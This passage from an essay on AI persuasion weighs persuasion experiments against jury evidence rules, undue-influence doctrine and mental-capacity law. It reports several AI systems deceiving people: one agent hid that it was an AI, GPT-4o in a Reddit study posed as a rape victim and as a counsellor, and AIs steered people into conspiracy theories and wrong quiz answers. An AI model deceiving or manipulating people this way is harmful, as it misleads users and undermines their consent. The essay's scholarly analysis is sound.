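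The experiment is still worrying because the AI did well by being attentive and always available while lying about what it was. This concern doesn't depend on how many facts it presented per minute. Mill protected only "undeceived" consent, and these volunteers did not know who they were agreeing with. Limiting message length would have done little to help them, because the agent already wrote short messages at a human pace.

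### People argue back less with an AI

The volunteers in that experiment thought they were talking to a human. People who know they are talking to a machine may behave differently. Geoff Tomaino, who studies marketing at the University of Florida, ran experiments with a colleague on mild matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. They told some participants that their partner was a chatbot and others that it was another participant. An AI wrote the replies to both groups and tried to move each person away from their starting view.

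Tomaino (2026) reports in *From People to Prompts* that participants argued less when they thought they were talking to an AI, and it persuaded them more as a result. In pilot studies, people said an AI was harder to persuade than a person. Many thought it couldn't really hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed in advance. They saw little point in arguing with it, so they didn't defend their own view.

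Most people don't hold their views about exercise strongly, and the effect may be weaker on topics they care about more. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* covers research in which an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories whether or not people recognized it as an AI. But if Tomaino is right at least about everyday choices, a label that only identifies an AI as a machine, like the one the GUARD Act would require on AI companions, could lower people's guard.

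A different label seems to help. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which people discussed one of 60 British policy questions with a chatbot. Before the conversation, some saw a card that disclosed the chatbot's persuasive purpose and printed its exact instructions. Disclosing the intent to persuade reduced persuasion. Adults can evidently use this information, unlike the young children who watched a commercial without understanding that it was meant to change what they wanted.

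### Few people reply outside the laboratory

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs of AI persuasion in politics and on social media after the American midterm elections of November 2026 and found almost none. This is surprising if AI systems out-persuade champion debaters, because they ought then to be winning elections and selling things everywhere.

He points out that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, that Republicans spent about 90% of it, and that Democrats then beat the polls by about four points in key races. But the experiments tested conversations, not advertisements, and many other things could have helped the Democrats. He also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread, and many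 had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. The posts may have failed because nobody read them, rather than because readers found them unconvincing.

Tadepalli's best evidence concerns campaigns that used chatbots much as the experimenters did. A growing number of campaigns were doing this before the midterms, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), and such chatbots can hold thousands of text conversations in a day. He cites CBS's figures for one campaign. Only 1.7% of the voters it contacted replied, and 10% to 20% of those who replied, or about two or three of every thousand contacted, stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.

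A group called Defend Our Courts had even less success in a Wisconsin court election. It told Wisconsin Public Radio that its virtual assistant had texted more than 1.1 million undecided voters and that just over 10,000, less than 1%, had answered. In the laboratory, everyone whose answers counted had agreed to take part, and the researchers paid them about £12 an hour.

People also dislike the prospect of AI canvassing, even before a chatbot contacts them, according to an experiment in the United States and Britain described in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026). The researchers expect this dislike to damage trust in campaigns and limit how many people such systems can reach. But AI may still save campaigns money. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs between $48 and $75 per voter persuaded, including the cost of reaching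 people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. Chatbots can also help a campaign without persuading anyone. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes bots that record what each voter wants so that the campaign can use it in later messages.

Linch puts current AI somewhere between the median human and the median professional at persuasion. This need not contradict Hackenburg and colleagues, because he is measuring something much broader, which includes building relationships, starting ideologies, holding a crowd's attention and shaping what everybody takes for granted. A system can beat a champion debater in a typed argument and still be mediocre at all of these. He admits that he relies more on his overall impression of the world than on experiments. That is reasonable when the experiments are so artificial, but an impression could easily miss persuasion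 that happens in private.

Withholding attention protects people best against persuaders they did not invite. Someone who ignores a campaign's texts may still open a chatbot every evening to ask about his health, his marriage or the news. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and that these conversations can shift their views. We cannot infer from the low reply rates what would happen if the maker of such a chatbot decided to use it to persuade.

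AI did do well in one test outside the laboratory. Linch describes how researchers in Zurich secretly had GPT-4o post on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. Its accounts did better than about 98% of human users. The AI also lied freely, posing for example as a rape victim and as a counsellor who specialized in abuse. The researchers have been heavily criticized for experimenting on people without telling them. But Linch thinks the test resembles real misuse more closely than most laboratory work does, because a dishonest persuader wouldn't ask permission either.

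### What the numbers show about maturity

An average shift of 13 points is very different from being unable to resist. Of the people who began by opposing a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, so about half did not. The human persuaders converted between 24% and 34% of such people. Nobody thinks the audience of a champion debater needs a guardian, and the AI was about one and a half times as persuasive. If people can be moved 8 points and still count as mature adults, the same is probably true at 13, unless the extra points come from something other than reasons.

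How far someone's opinion shifts is a poor measure of their maturity. A man who learns that a policy he likes would close his mother's hospital ought to move by far more than 13 points. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) examined what sort of people change their minds after talking to an AI. They tended to trust AI more, to be more agreeable and extraverted, and to have a higher need for cognition, which roughly means that they enjoy thinking things through. Trusting AI more looks like a weakness, but enjoying thinking is close to what Mill hoped for in a citizen.

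An AI could become far better than any human at persuasion without deceiving anybody. Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that the easiest way to persuade someone to act is to find an action that is in their interest and show them the evidence. A sufficiently intelligent system would be superhumanly good at finding actions that benefit both the listener and whoever runs the system. Suppose an energy company's AI found that a pensioner would save £300 a year on a tariff that also suited the company, and she switched after checking the figures. She would have improved her situation through discussion, and Mill defined maturity as the ability to do that. Binder may be too optimistic about how often the listener's interests and the company's coincide, but he is right that a high success rate doesn't prove manipulation.

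False claims are a much more serious problem for Mill's view, because discussion can't correct errors if false claims persuade as well as true ones. AI persuaders can promote either. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo discussed the evidence with 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory, and their belief fell by about 20%. In later research led by Costello, AI talked people into conspiracy theories. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also better than human persuaders with cash incentives at steering quiz takers, who earned more when it told them the truth and less when it deceived them.

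The number of claims makes this worse. The unrestricted AI in the debating experiments made more than two checkable claims a minute, and the platform ended the conversation if either side was inactive for four minutes. Listeners who wanted to look up even a handful of the claims would have had to do it afterwards, so they made up their minds without the means of correction that Mill relied on. They were in much the same position as the hurried listener in Tsai's example, except that some of the reasons they heard were false.

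These results don't show that the listeners lacked ordinary understanding. People are bad at spotting false claims from human persuaders too, and the AI produced more claims. When it wrote at a human pace, it did no better than a coached debater. That suggests the problem lies in the conditions of the conversation, which a rule about the machine could correct without restricting the listener. For example, a rule could limit the length and speed of political messages from chatbots. This would be a drawback for the many people who want long, quick answers to their questions, and it would do nothing about an AI that wins trust slowly over WhatsApp.

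The fading of the effect is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The conversations didn't leave most people permanently under the AI's influence, but people may have drifted back to their old opinions because they forgot the arguments rather than because they saw through them. They had also usually talked to the AI only once about each subject. Someone with an AI companion might hear the same case every night, and Hackenburg and colleagues say that researchers still need to find out whether the effects of repeated conversations last or build up.

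If the gap between AI persuaders and adults were like the one between adults and small children, the results would be quite different. Suppose researchers had an AI argue about questions whose answers anyone could check, defending the true answer to some people and a false one to others, chosen at random. They would warn everybody that the AI might be lying, and let them look things up, leave at any time, and sleep on it before answering. Mature adults should move much further towards true answers than towards false ones. If the AI moved them a long way in both directions, by nearly the same amount and on almost any subject, they would no longer be able to learn from discussion with it.

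The experiment in which preschoolers heard that Sam Stone was clumsy gives a rough idea of how large an AI's effect on adults would have to be for them to resemble young children. To match the result for the youngest children, the AI would have to get about seven in ten adults to assert a particular falsehood that only one in ten would otherwise believe, and many would have to stick to it when challenged. The adults would also have to remain easy to fool after practice. If a week's training made them much harder to fool, they would resemble inexperienced adults more than four-year-olds.

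No experiment has come close to such a result, though none has combined all these conditions. The evidence on warnings and knowledge suggests that adults can still protect themselves to some extent. Telling people about a chatbot's purpose made it less persuasive. The AI's lead over human persuaders was also smaller among listeners who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points).

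## Jurors: competent adults shielded from evidence

Courts regularly keep true and relevant evidence from adults whom nobody considers immature. Jurors can still vote, sign contracts and raise children during a trial. Yet if the defendant has two earlier convictions for burglary, the judge will often keep them from the jury. This is epistemic paternalism towards competent adults, and a similar approach might protect people from AI persuaders without making anyone a ward.

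### Why courts hide a criminal record

Rule 404 of the U.S. Federal Rules of Evidence stops prosecutors from arguing that a defendant probably committed a crime because his earlier crimes show a criminal character. They may still use an earlier crime to prove something more specific, such as a motive or a plan. Under Rule 403, a judge may exclude other relevant evidence if the risk of misleading or prejudicing the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof.

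In *Michelson v. United States* (1948), the Supreme Court explained that courts exclude evidence of bad character, such as a criminal record, because it weighs too much with jurors and may "overpersuade" them, not because it is irrelevant. Fratantonio, in *Can Epistemic Paternalistic Practice Make Us Better Epistemic Agents?*, describes the rule as a standard example of epistemic paternalism, because its defenders expect jurors to overestimate what a defendant's character proves. Jurors might also make a different mistake, judging the evidence correctly but convicting a defendant they dislike on weaker proof than they would demand against anyone else.

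Jurors lose some liberty outside the courtroom too. Judges tell them not to look up the defendant or discuss the case at home. In England and Wales, a juror who researches the case during the trial commits a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. The ban on research ends with the trial, and jurors may then read what newspapers print about the defendant's past.

Shielding jurors from evidence doesn't depend on a special standard of maturity. Since the Criminal Justice Act 2003, English juries have heard about defendants' bad character much more often than before, through seven routes set out in the Act, but nobody takes this to mean that English jurors are more mature than American ones.

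### What mock jurors did with the record

In *On the Inefficacy of Limiting Instructions* (1985), Roselle Wissler and Michael Saks asked adults to read about a trial for car theft or murder and give a verdict. Some learned that the defendant had an earlier conviction and were instructed to use it only to judge whether he was a truthful witness. When the earlier conviction was for the same crime, 75% found him guilty, compared with about 43% when he had no record. But the record made little difference to how truthful they thought he was, so they had apparently used it as evidence of his guilt despite the instruction.

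Discussion doesn't reliably stop jurors from being swayed by a defendant's criminal record. In a 1975 experiment by Valerie Hans and Anthony Doob, small groups deliberated about a burglary case. Of the groups that knew the defendant had a record, 40% convicted, compared with none of the groups that didn't know of one.

In *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (2006), Nancy Steblay and colleagues combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence shifted jurors' verdicts toward the side it favored, even when a judge told them to ignore it. Jurors sometimes complied better when the judge explained why the evidence was inadmissible.

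These experiments show that people use a criminal record when a judge has told them not to, but not that they give it too much weight. If a man with three convictions for car theft is much more likely than average to have stolen a car, some rise in guilty verdicts is reasonable, and a researcher would need to know how large it should be before calling jurors irrational. The mock jurors also knew that nobody would go to prison.

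Judges also have difficulty disregarding inadmissible evidence. In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005), Andrew Wistrich, Chris Guthrie and Jeffrey Rachlinski gave judges hypothetical cases. Inadmissible information, including a criminal record, often influenced the judges' decisions. A judge can still protect jurors without being wiser than they are, because the person who sees the excluded evidence usually isn't the one who decides on guilt.

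### Goldman's argument and Ahlstrom-Vij's conditions

In a 1991 article, the philosopher Alvin Goldman used the rules of evidence to introduce epistemic paternalism. As Joshi (2025) explains in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*, Goldman starts from a principle most philosophers accept, that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have and gather more when they can easily do so. It seems to follow that anyone who controls what another person learns should pass on all the relevant evidence. Goldman rejects this rule because a judge who breaks it by hiding a criminal record seems to act correctly if jurors then reach the truth more often.

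He would judge each kind of interference by whether it leads people to more true beliefs and fewer false ones. He also requires good reason to think that whoever controls the evidence is an expert. His argument shows only that withholding evidence is sometimes justified, but one good exception is enough to defeat a universal rule.

Pritchard (2013), in *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value*, quotes Goldman as saying that the rules protect jurors from their own "folly", as parents keep dangerous toys away from a child. But Pritchard notes, as Goldman did, that the rules mainly benefit the defendant. Unlike a seat-belt law, which protects the driver who has to wear the belt, the rule about criminal records protects someone else from the juror's mistakes.

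Shielding jurors from evidence is much easier to square with Mill than shielding adults for their own good. A juror with a false belief can send an innocent man to prison, so society may restrict what she hears to prevent harm to others. The jury rule therefore gives little support to shielding, for example, an adult who is choosing a pension. It might give more support to shielding voters, who also have power over other people. In *Considerations on Representative Government*, Mill compared a vote with "the verdict of a juryman", but he concluded that people should vote openly so that their neighbours could hold them to account, and did not propose to control what they read.

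Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij defended a wider use of epistemic paternalism in a 2013 book. He argues that people overestimate their own reliability, so they don't adopt the methods that would correct their errors. A doctor who trusts her own eye, for instance, sees no need for a statistical model that diagnoses more accurately. Croce, in *Epistemic Paternalism and Epistemic Authority*, gives the example of a health department that makes clinicians use such models. Ahlstrom-Vij sets two conditions for justified interference:

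- The available evidence must make it highly likely that the interference improves somebody's beliefs and leaves nobody with worse ones. He calls this the burden-of-proof condition.
- The reasons for interfering that concern true belief must not conflict with reasons of other kinds, such as privacy or fairness. He calls this the alignment condition.

The rule about criminal records plausibly meets the alignment condition, because fairness to the defendant also supports it. It may meet the burden-of-proof condition too, depending on whether jurors give records too much weight. Both conditions would be harder to meet for a filter on what millions of adults hear from AI systems. Some of those adults would almost certainly miss a true claim they needed, and a company could hardly inspect everyone's private conversations without giving people a strong reason to object.

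Even a successful filter might leave people no better at reasoning. Fratantonio imagines Jenny, who believes whatever she reads, including fantasy novels. If her parents leave only history books in the house, Jenny will form true beliefs about the past, which may even count as knowledge, but she will still believe the next fantasy novel she finds. This matters little for jurors, who may serve only once, but a good deal for adults who must deal with persuasive machines every day.

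### Spillovers and disrespect

Joshi argues that withholding evidence to correct one belief can damage other beliefs, an effect he calls an epistemic spillover. In his example, Mustard knows that Wadsworth killed Green and wants Peacock to believe it too. He doesn't tell her that Green's former wife, Scarlett, left the house that evening, because he expects her to make too much of it given the couple's bitter divorce. Peacock comes to believe that Wadsworth did it.

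But Peacock knows, and Mustard doesn't, that Scarlett works in insurance and has gambling debts, and that Green had just discovered that Wadsworth was committing insurance fraud. If Peacock had known that Scarlett was at the house, she would have realized that Scarlett was part of the fraud. In one version of the story, Peacock has nothing to tell the authorities, and they convict the innocent Mrs White. Joshi holds Mustard partly responsible.

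To avoid such accidents, a paternalist has to know what else the other person knows. Joshi cites research in which people who were more politically active and tried harder to persuade others were more likely to misjudge their opponents' beliefs. Experts have a further problem, because a fact that misleads people about one subject may be important to another in which the expert has no training.

A defender of filters could reply that spillovers might do good as often as harm. Joshi answers that people usually see where evidence points, so taking true evidence away will tend to make their beliefs worse. This answer is weaker when a filter removes false claims, since people lose less by not hearing them. Still, people can learn something even from a lie. If a filter hides the false claims that an insurer's AI system sends a customer, she may go on trusting the insurer.

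A court limits spillovers by asking jurors about one defendant and one set of charges. If a juror leaves the trial with a mistaken idea about how burglars choose houses, the effects will probably be small. A filter on everything an adult hears about medicine, money and politics could affect beliefs that nobody thought to check.

The charge of disrespect doesn't depend on whether shielding works. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, imagines Anna and Bob discussing abortion. Anna supports abortion rights and knows facts about fetal development that would make Bob doubt her position. She thinks he would be wrong to doubt it, so she doesn't mention the facts. Breakey argues that she wrongs him in three ways: he never agreed to such a discussion, she treats him as someone who can't be trusted with reasons, and she weakens his control over his own life.

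Breakey thinks Anna's method fails a "sunlight test", because it would stop working if Bob understood what she was doing. The jury rule does much better. Jurors know that lawyers aren't allowed to tell them everything, and the rule still works. But they don't choose the arrangement, since jury service is usually compulsory.

Bullock, in *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, asks why better beliefs should count in favour of interfering at all. If they are valuable because they improve people's lives, it's hard to see why this kind of paternalism should be easier to justify than any other, and the usual objections to paternalism apply. If they are valuable only as beliefs, their value seems too slight to justify overruling an adult. For example, a man who thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia would know more if someone corrected him, but that wouldn't justify taking away his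 misleading atlas.

### Can giving people reasons be paternalistic?

A public service could answer each misleading claim from an AI persuader and leave adults to make up their own minds. This seems less disrespectful than hiding the claims from them, but George Tsai thinks giving someone many reasons can be paternalistic too, as when a father does so because he doesn't trust his daughter to choose law school over philosophy.

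Bondy (2024), in *Can Rational Persuasion Be Epistemically Paternalistic?*, argues that if rational persuasion is ever paternalistic, it is epistemically paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with someone's inquiry. But he denies that Tsai's case does much to show this, because the father falls short of the ideal of rational persuasion. That seems right, since the father leaves his daughter little time to weigh the reasons.

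It is also not enough for each reason to be true. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion* (McKenna, 2025) describes a historian who sticks to facts but picks only those that make a favourite figure look good. McKenna calls this manipulative, and argues more generally that a method of persuasion can produce a rational change of mind and still be wrong to use. A service that overwhelmed people with one-sided rebuttals would therefore repeat the faults of the AI it was answering. It would do better to give a short, representative answer and let people ask for more.

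### When a convincing argument proves little

The concern so far has been that the persuader's arguments might give people false beliefs. Deller (2026) argues in *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* that these arguments would also undermine people's grounds for beliefs that happen to be true. McKenna (2026) summarizes and then criticizes Deller's argument in *Persuasive Capacity, Not Persuasive Power*.

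Deller expects developers to make AI more persuasive faster than they make it more truthful. People can tell when an argument has persuaded them, so developers can train a system to persuade. But people often can't tell whether the argument's conclusion is true, especially once the system knows more than they do. The result would be many convincing arguments with false conclusions or bad reasons.

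Deller compares this with a test for diamonds. Jewellers used to identify diamonds by how well they conducted heat, until manufacturers began mass-producing moissanite in the 1990s. Moissanite passes the same test, so once it was common, passing became weak evidence that a stone was a diamond. Similarly, an argument's persuasiveness would no longer indicate that it was good. Philosophers call this an undercutting defeater, meaning a reason to stop relying on a piece of evidence, but not to think the conclusion false.

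Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much a convincing argument would be worth. Suppose Nadia thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true. An AI system then argues for it, and she knows that she finds such arguments convincing 90% of the time when the claim is true and 80% of the time when it is false. If this one convinces her, the probability should become:

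P(true, given that it convinced her) = (0.9 × 0.5) ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.45 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 0.53

Of 100 such claims, 50 are true and 50 are false. The arguments convince Nadia of 45 true claims and 40 false ones, so only 45 of the 85 convincing arguments support something true. She may feel almost certain, but she should have raised her confidence only from 50% to about 53%. If only 30% of the false claims had convinced her, she should have raised it to 75%.

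She would learn more from an argument that failed to convince her. The persuader nearly always succeeds, but it fails with 5 of the true claims and 10 of the false ones, so a failure should lower her estimate of the chance that the claim is true from 50% to about 33%.

Checking the evidence would help her much more than listening longer. Suppose that after the argument has convinced her, she looks up the evidence in a source that supports 95% of true claims and 20% of false ones. If the source's errors are unrelated to which arguments she finds convincing, its support should raise her confidence in the claim from 53% to about 84%.

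The numbers are invented, but the experiments in which AI talked people into conspiracy theories give Deller's premise some support. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), restricting the AI to accurate information made it much worse at spreading these beliefs, which suggests that requiring accuracy could make its arguments better evidence.

McKenna accepts Deller's conclusion but thinks the main danger is the number of arguments, not how powerful each one is. AI can produce decent arguments for every side of a question at almost no cost. Since the conclusions contradict one another, many must be false, and nobody could examine more than a few properly. The danger exists even if AI is no more persuasive than good human writers. McKenna points out that moissanite only had to pass the diamond test and be plentiful, not pass the test better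 than diamonds did.

He also argues that Deller's reasoning would otherwise imply that nobody can learn anything from intellectuals, who have always written persuasive arguments for incompatible conclusions. We think people can learn from them, and McKenna's explanation is that good arguments used to take a long time to write.

In Nadia's calculation, a more powerful persuader raises the 80%, the rate at which false claims convince her, while a flood of competing arguments can lower the 50% she starts with. If five AI systems each defend a different explanation of why a bridge collapsed, at most one in five is right. Even if only 30% of the false explanations would convince her, she should give any explanation that convinces her no more than about a 43% chance of being right. McKenna's version needs fewer assumptions about future technology, and it fits the experiments in which AI beat champion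 debaters mainly by making more claims. But someone who talks to a single chatbot every evening may never hear the competing arguments, so the persuader's power matters more for her.

### Shielding adults or letting them discount arguments

Deller's argument gives a capable adult a reason to trust a certain kind of evidence less. It doesn't show that adults are incapable of judging evidence. Nadia could decide for herself to trust such evidence less, and doing so would be a sign of maturity.

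In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around planetary catastrophes, as a young man and thinking him obviously right. Then he read the rebuttals and thought them obviously right, then the replies to the rebuttals, and so on. He stopped going back and forth after reading other crackpots, who seemed equally convincing but contradicted one another. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to accept what professors of archaeology said. He points out that this follows from Bayes' rule, because if false arguments sound as good as true ones, how good an argument sounds is no evidence that it is true.

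Alexander knew which subject he was bad at and whom he could ask instead. A four-year-old couldn't do this. The preschoolers who came to believe that Sam Stone had torn a book didn't know that repeated leading questions were likely to fool them.

However, Alexander admits that people who refuse to believe anything "weird" will also reject true claims, and that in some circles it sounds weird to deny astrology. He thinks people who take strange arguments seriously are the ones who discover when everybody else is wrong. If all adults stopped responding to arguments from anyone, discussion could no longer improve them, and they would fail Mill's test in the opposite way from people who believe everything. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) considers the possibilities that persuasive AI makes people humbler, that it leaves them stuck in their existing views, and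 that true arguments keep an advantage.

So people would need to discount selectively, which depends on knowing when they are dealing with a machine. According to *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025), people are more critical of arguments when they know or suspect that AI is involved. This seems to conflict with Tomaino's finding that people argued back less, and gave way more, when they thought their partner was an AI. Perhaps people judge a machine's arguments harshly when asked to evaluate them, but don't bother to contest them in conversation.

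The mock-jury experiments are the strongest reason to doubt that discounting will be enough. Nadia is like a juror whom the judge has told to disregard something. She has heard the argument and knows how little it should count, but it may move her anyway. If so, she would do better to act before she hears it, and could refuse to discuss politics with a chatbot or install software that blocks unsolicited sales talk.

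Such software would control her evidence, but it wouldn't be paternalism, because she would have chosen the restriction and could remove it. Deller's argument therefore supports helping adults discount and block AI arguments before it supports blocking those arguments against their will. Researchers could test whether that help is enough by telling people how often an AI's arguments are false and measuring how far their beliefs still move. The case for compulsory shielding would be stronger if people who understood the numbers still changed their minds almost as much and couldn't bring themselves to use the blocking tools.

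### What a filter could keep from the courtroom

If a government required every AI company to block persuasion that officials considered likely to mislead adults, it could cite the rules of evidence as a precedent. But it would have trouble keeping the features that make those rules acceptable.

Jury rules restrict only what jurors may learn about the case they are deciding. An accountant on a jury can't be told about the defendant's past burglaries, but she can still read whatever she likes about tax. A filter on what chatbots say could be similarly narrow if it applied only to life insurance sales, for example, where officials might learn which claims regularly mislead people. A general filter would need experts on every subject that people discuss with chatbots.

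A general filter would also have no natural end, whereas a trial ends and jurors know roughly when. A filter limited to an election could operate for the two weeks before the vote and then switch off.

Publicity is easier to preserve. The government could publish the filter's rules, and the software could mark each place where it had removed something, so that users would know to look elsewhere. Publishing the rules would be riskier in one respect than it is in court. A defendant can't change his criminal record after reading Rule 404, but a company could train its system to persuade people in ways the filter's rules didn't cover.

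Courts also let both sides argue over what the jury hears. If the prosecutor wants to mention an old burglary, the defence can object while the jury is out of the room, and a higher court may later review the judge's decision. Chatbots send too many millions of messages a day for each to get a hearing, but the government could hold hearings on general categories, such as invented statistics in political conversations, and have outsiders inspect samples of what the filter blocked. A prosecutor knows what the judge has excluded and has every reason to object, but users wouldn't know which arguments they had missed, so someone would have to represent them.

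Rule 403 lets judges exclude evidence because it needlessly repeats what the jury has heard, and a similar power would suit McKenna's worry particularly well. Officials could enforce a limit on how many arguments an AI system sends on one topic without deciding which arguments were true.

If a filter removed a superhuman persuader's arguments because of their content, somebody would have to examine what it removed. A judge who reads about an old burglary may think worse of the defendant, but she doesn't give the verdict, and the evidence isn't an argument about what juries should hear. The filter's human reviewers would spend their days reading the arguments most likely to mislead them, including arguments for letting such arguments through. They might reduce the risk by working in rotation, or by checking facts without reading the whole argument.

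## Adults the law protects without calling them children

The rules of evidence mainly protect defendants from jurors' mistakes. Other parts of the law protect an adult from someone who has influence over him, or from a decision he lacks the capacity to make. These laws give judges options besides leaving an adult alone or appointing a guardian for him, and they may be a better model for dealing with persuasive machines than the law on minors.

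### When a court cancels a gift

English courts can cancel a gift or contract for undue influence, where one party had so much influence over the other that the other did not exercise free judgement. Ridge (2017), in *The Equitable Doctrine of Undue Influence*, compares direct proof of such influence to proof of duress, though courts accept a wider range of conduct as undue influence. Pressure inside a family or a church rarely has witnesses, so claimants can also rely on a presumption of undue influence.

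The Privy Council's *Della Vallery Nolan nee Jude and another (Respondents) v Vandyke Jude (Appellant)* (2024) restates the current test. The Privy Council is the final court of appeal for several Commonwealth countries, and the case concerned land in St Lucia, which has the same law on this point as England. The claimant must show two things:

- The parties had a relationship of influence. The law automatically counts doctor and patient, solicitor and client, and spiritual adviser and follower. In other cases the claimant has to prove it from the facts.
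- Ordinary motives do not readily explain the transaction. A patient who gives her doctor a box of chocolates needs no explanation, but a patient who gives him her house does.

If the claimant shows both, the person who gained must prove that the giver decided freely and independently. They usually do this by showing that the giver had proper advice from a qualified outsider, such as a lawyer.

The Court of Appeal case *Hammond v Osborn & Anor* (2002) concerned a gift of £297,005 from Dennis Pritler, a retired teacher in his seventies who lived alone in Essex and had trouble walking. In 1998 a neighbour, Susan Osborn, found him holding on to railings outside a supermarket and helped him home. She began doing his shopping, found him collapsed under his kitchen table that July, and later gave him two meals a day. He told her several times that he wanted her to have his savings, and she politely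 said nothing. In September 1999, back in hospital, he told her where to find the papers and asked her to cash in his investments and keep the money. She did so with the help of her son, a former bank branch manager. Pritler died that November without a will, and one of his cousins sued.

The trial judge largely believed Mrs Osborn. He found that Pritler had enough mental capacity to understand the gift, and that he had thought of it himself without any pressure or hint from her. The Court of Appeal left those findings in place but cancelled the gift anyway. Her lawyers had conceded that Pritler trusted her and that the gift was large enough to raise the presumption, so she had to prove that he made it after "full, free and informed thought". She couldn't, because nobody had told him how much money was involved, that it was almost 92% of his assets apart from the house, or that cashing in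 the investments would bring a tax bill of nearly £50,000, far more than the cash he had left. Lord Justice Ward quoted a textbook's summary of the principle: "The problem is not lack of understanding but lack of independence."

Mrs Osborn had also lied to the family's solicitors after the death, but the result did not depend on that. The judges held that even blameless conduct would not have saved the gift. They quoted at length from the Court of Appeal's *Allcard v. Skinner*, an 1887 case about a woman who gave her property to a religious sisterhood she had joined. Lord Justice Bowen found "no duress, no incompetency, no want of mental power" on her part, and insisted that she could do what she liked with her property. He described the rule as "a fetter placed on the conscience of the recipient". (She lost anyway. She had left the sisterhood in 1879 and sued only in 1885, and most of the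 judges thought she had waited too long.)

Bowen's description is mostly right, but cancelling a gift can also defeat the giver's wishes. Pritler had talked about this gift for nearly a year, and the money went to cousins he had not chosen. If he meant it, the cancellation frustrated him about as completely as a guardian could have. While he was alive, though, he could have given the money away after a proper talk with a solicitor. Legal advice is not always enough. In Estates Gazette's *Pesticcio v Huet and others*, the giver's own solicitor had advised him, but the court still cancelled the gift, without finding that the recipient had acted dishonestly.

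Suppose a widower talks to an AI companion every night for a year, and it persuades him to pay its maker £40,000 for lifetime membership. If a court treated this as a relationship of influence, it would presume undue influence unless the company proved that he had decided independently. The company could not win just by showing that he understood the contract, or that the companion never lied to him. The judges in *Allcard* defended this presumption by arguing that such influence is often impossible to prove. The company might have a transcript of every conversation, which would help, but the transcript would not show what the widower would have done without the companion.

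The doctrine would miss much machine persuasion because it depends on trust, not skill. Mrs Osborn apparently never argued for anything. An insurer's chatbot that talked a stranger into a policy in ten minutes might be the most persuasive speaker he had ever met and still have no relationship with him that a court would recognize. Courts can also undo only transactions, so they can't give back a vote or a lost friendship. They act only after somebody sues, and by then the money may be gone.

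### One decision at a time

Undue influence can catch people who would decide perfectly well if left alone. Some adults would not, and doctors and courts need a way to tell who they are. American clinicians widely use a test of four abilities. According to Bromwich and Millum, Paul Appelbaum, Thomas Grisso and their colleagues based it on American statutes and court decisions, clinical experience and ethical analysis. A patient has capacity if she can:

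- communicate a choice;
- understand the relevant information;
- appreciate her own situation and what each choice would mean for her;
- reason about her options.

A person can understand information without appreciating that it applies to them. A woman with gangrene may repeat everything the surgeon has told her about the condition and still insist that her own foot is just dirty.

The test is better suited to decisions about surgery than to everyday ones. Bromwich and Millum point out that a typical eight-year-old lacks the abilities the test requires for most decisions, yet she can buy a toy or agree to a hug. Using the test to decide which adults could safely talk to a chatbot would probably exclude many who manage their own lives without trouble.

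The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, has a similar list. As Szerletics summarizes it, a person cannot make a decision if he is unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate his choice. The test applies to a particular decision at a particular time, so a woman with dementia may be able to decide something on Tuesday morning that she could not decide on Monday night. Anyone assessing her must presume that she can decide, and must take all practicable steps to help her before concluding that she cannot. They may not treat her as incapable merely because her decision is unwise. Mill would have liked this rule, since he worried about juries punishing eccentrics.

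This broke with the older legal tradition of treating competence as all or nothing. *Competence, paternalism, and public policy for mentally retarded people*, whose title uses the language of its time, argues against that tradition. It defends laws that give a guardian authority over only some matters, arguing that they allow people more freedom without removing protection they need.

Under the Act, a person lacks capacity only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain causes their inability to decide. If the widower is healthy, he has capacity, however far his AI companion outmatches him. The Act therefore rules out the comparative view, on which he would lose control of his affairs because the companion was cleverer than he was. But for the same reason, it can't protect a healthy man whom somebody else is controlling.

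In England, the High Court can also protect adults who have capacity under the Mental Capacity Act but whose will another person is overriding. The Court of Appeal confirmed this in *DL v A Local Authority* (2012), a case about a man in his fifties who lived with his parents, aged about 85 and 90. The council alleged that he bullied them, controlled who could visit, and was pressing his father to sign over the house. It brought the case on the basis that the parents had capacity. The orders restrained the son and left his parents free to make their own decisions.

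A court might use the same power against a company whose AI companion was trying to influence one person, by ordering the company to keep the companion from discussing money with him for six months. It could hardly do this for a million customers, since each case needs evidence about a particular relationship. A legislature would have to write a general rule about the product.

### Guardians and supporters

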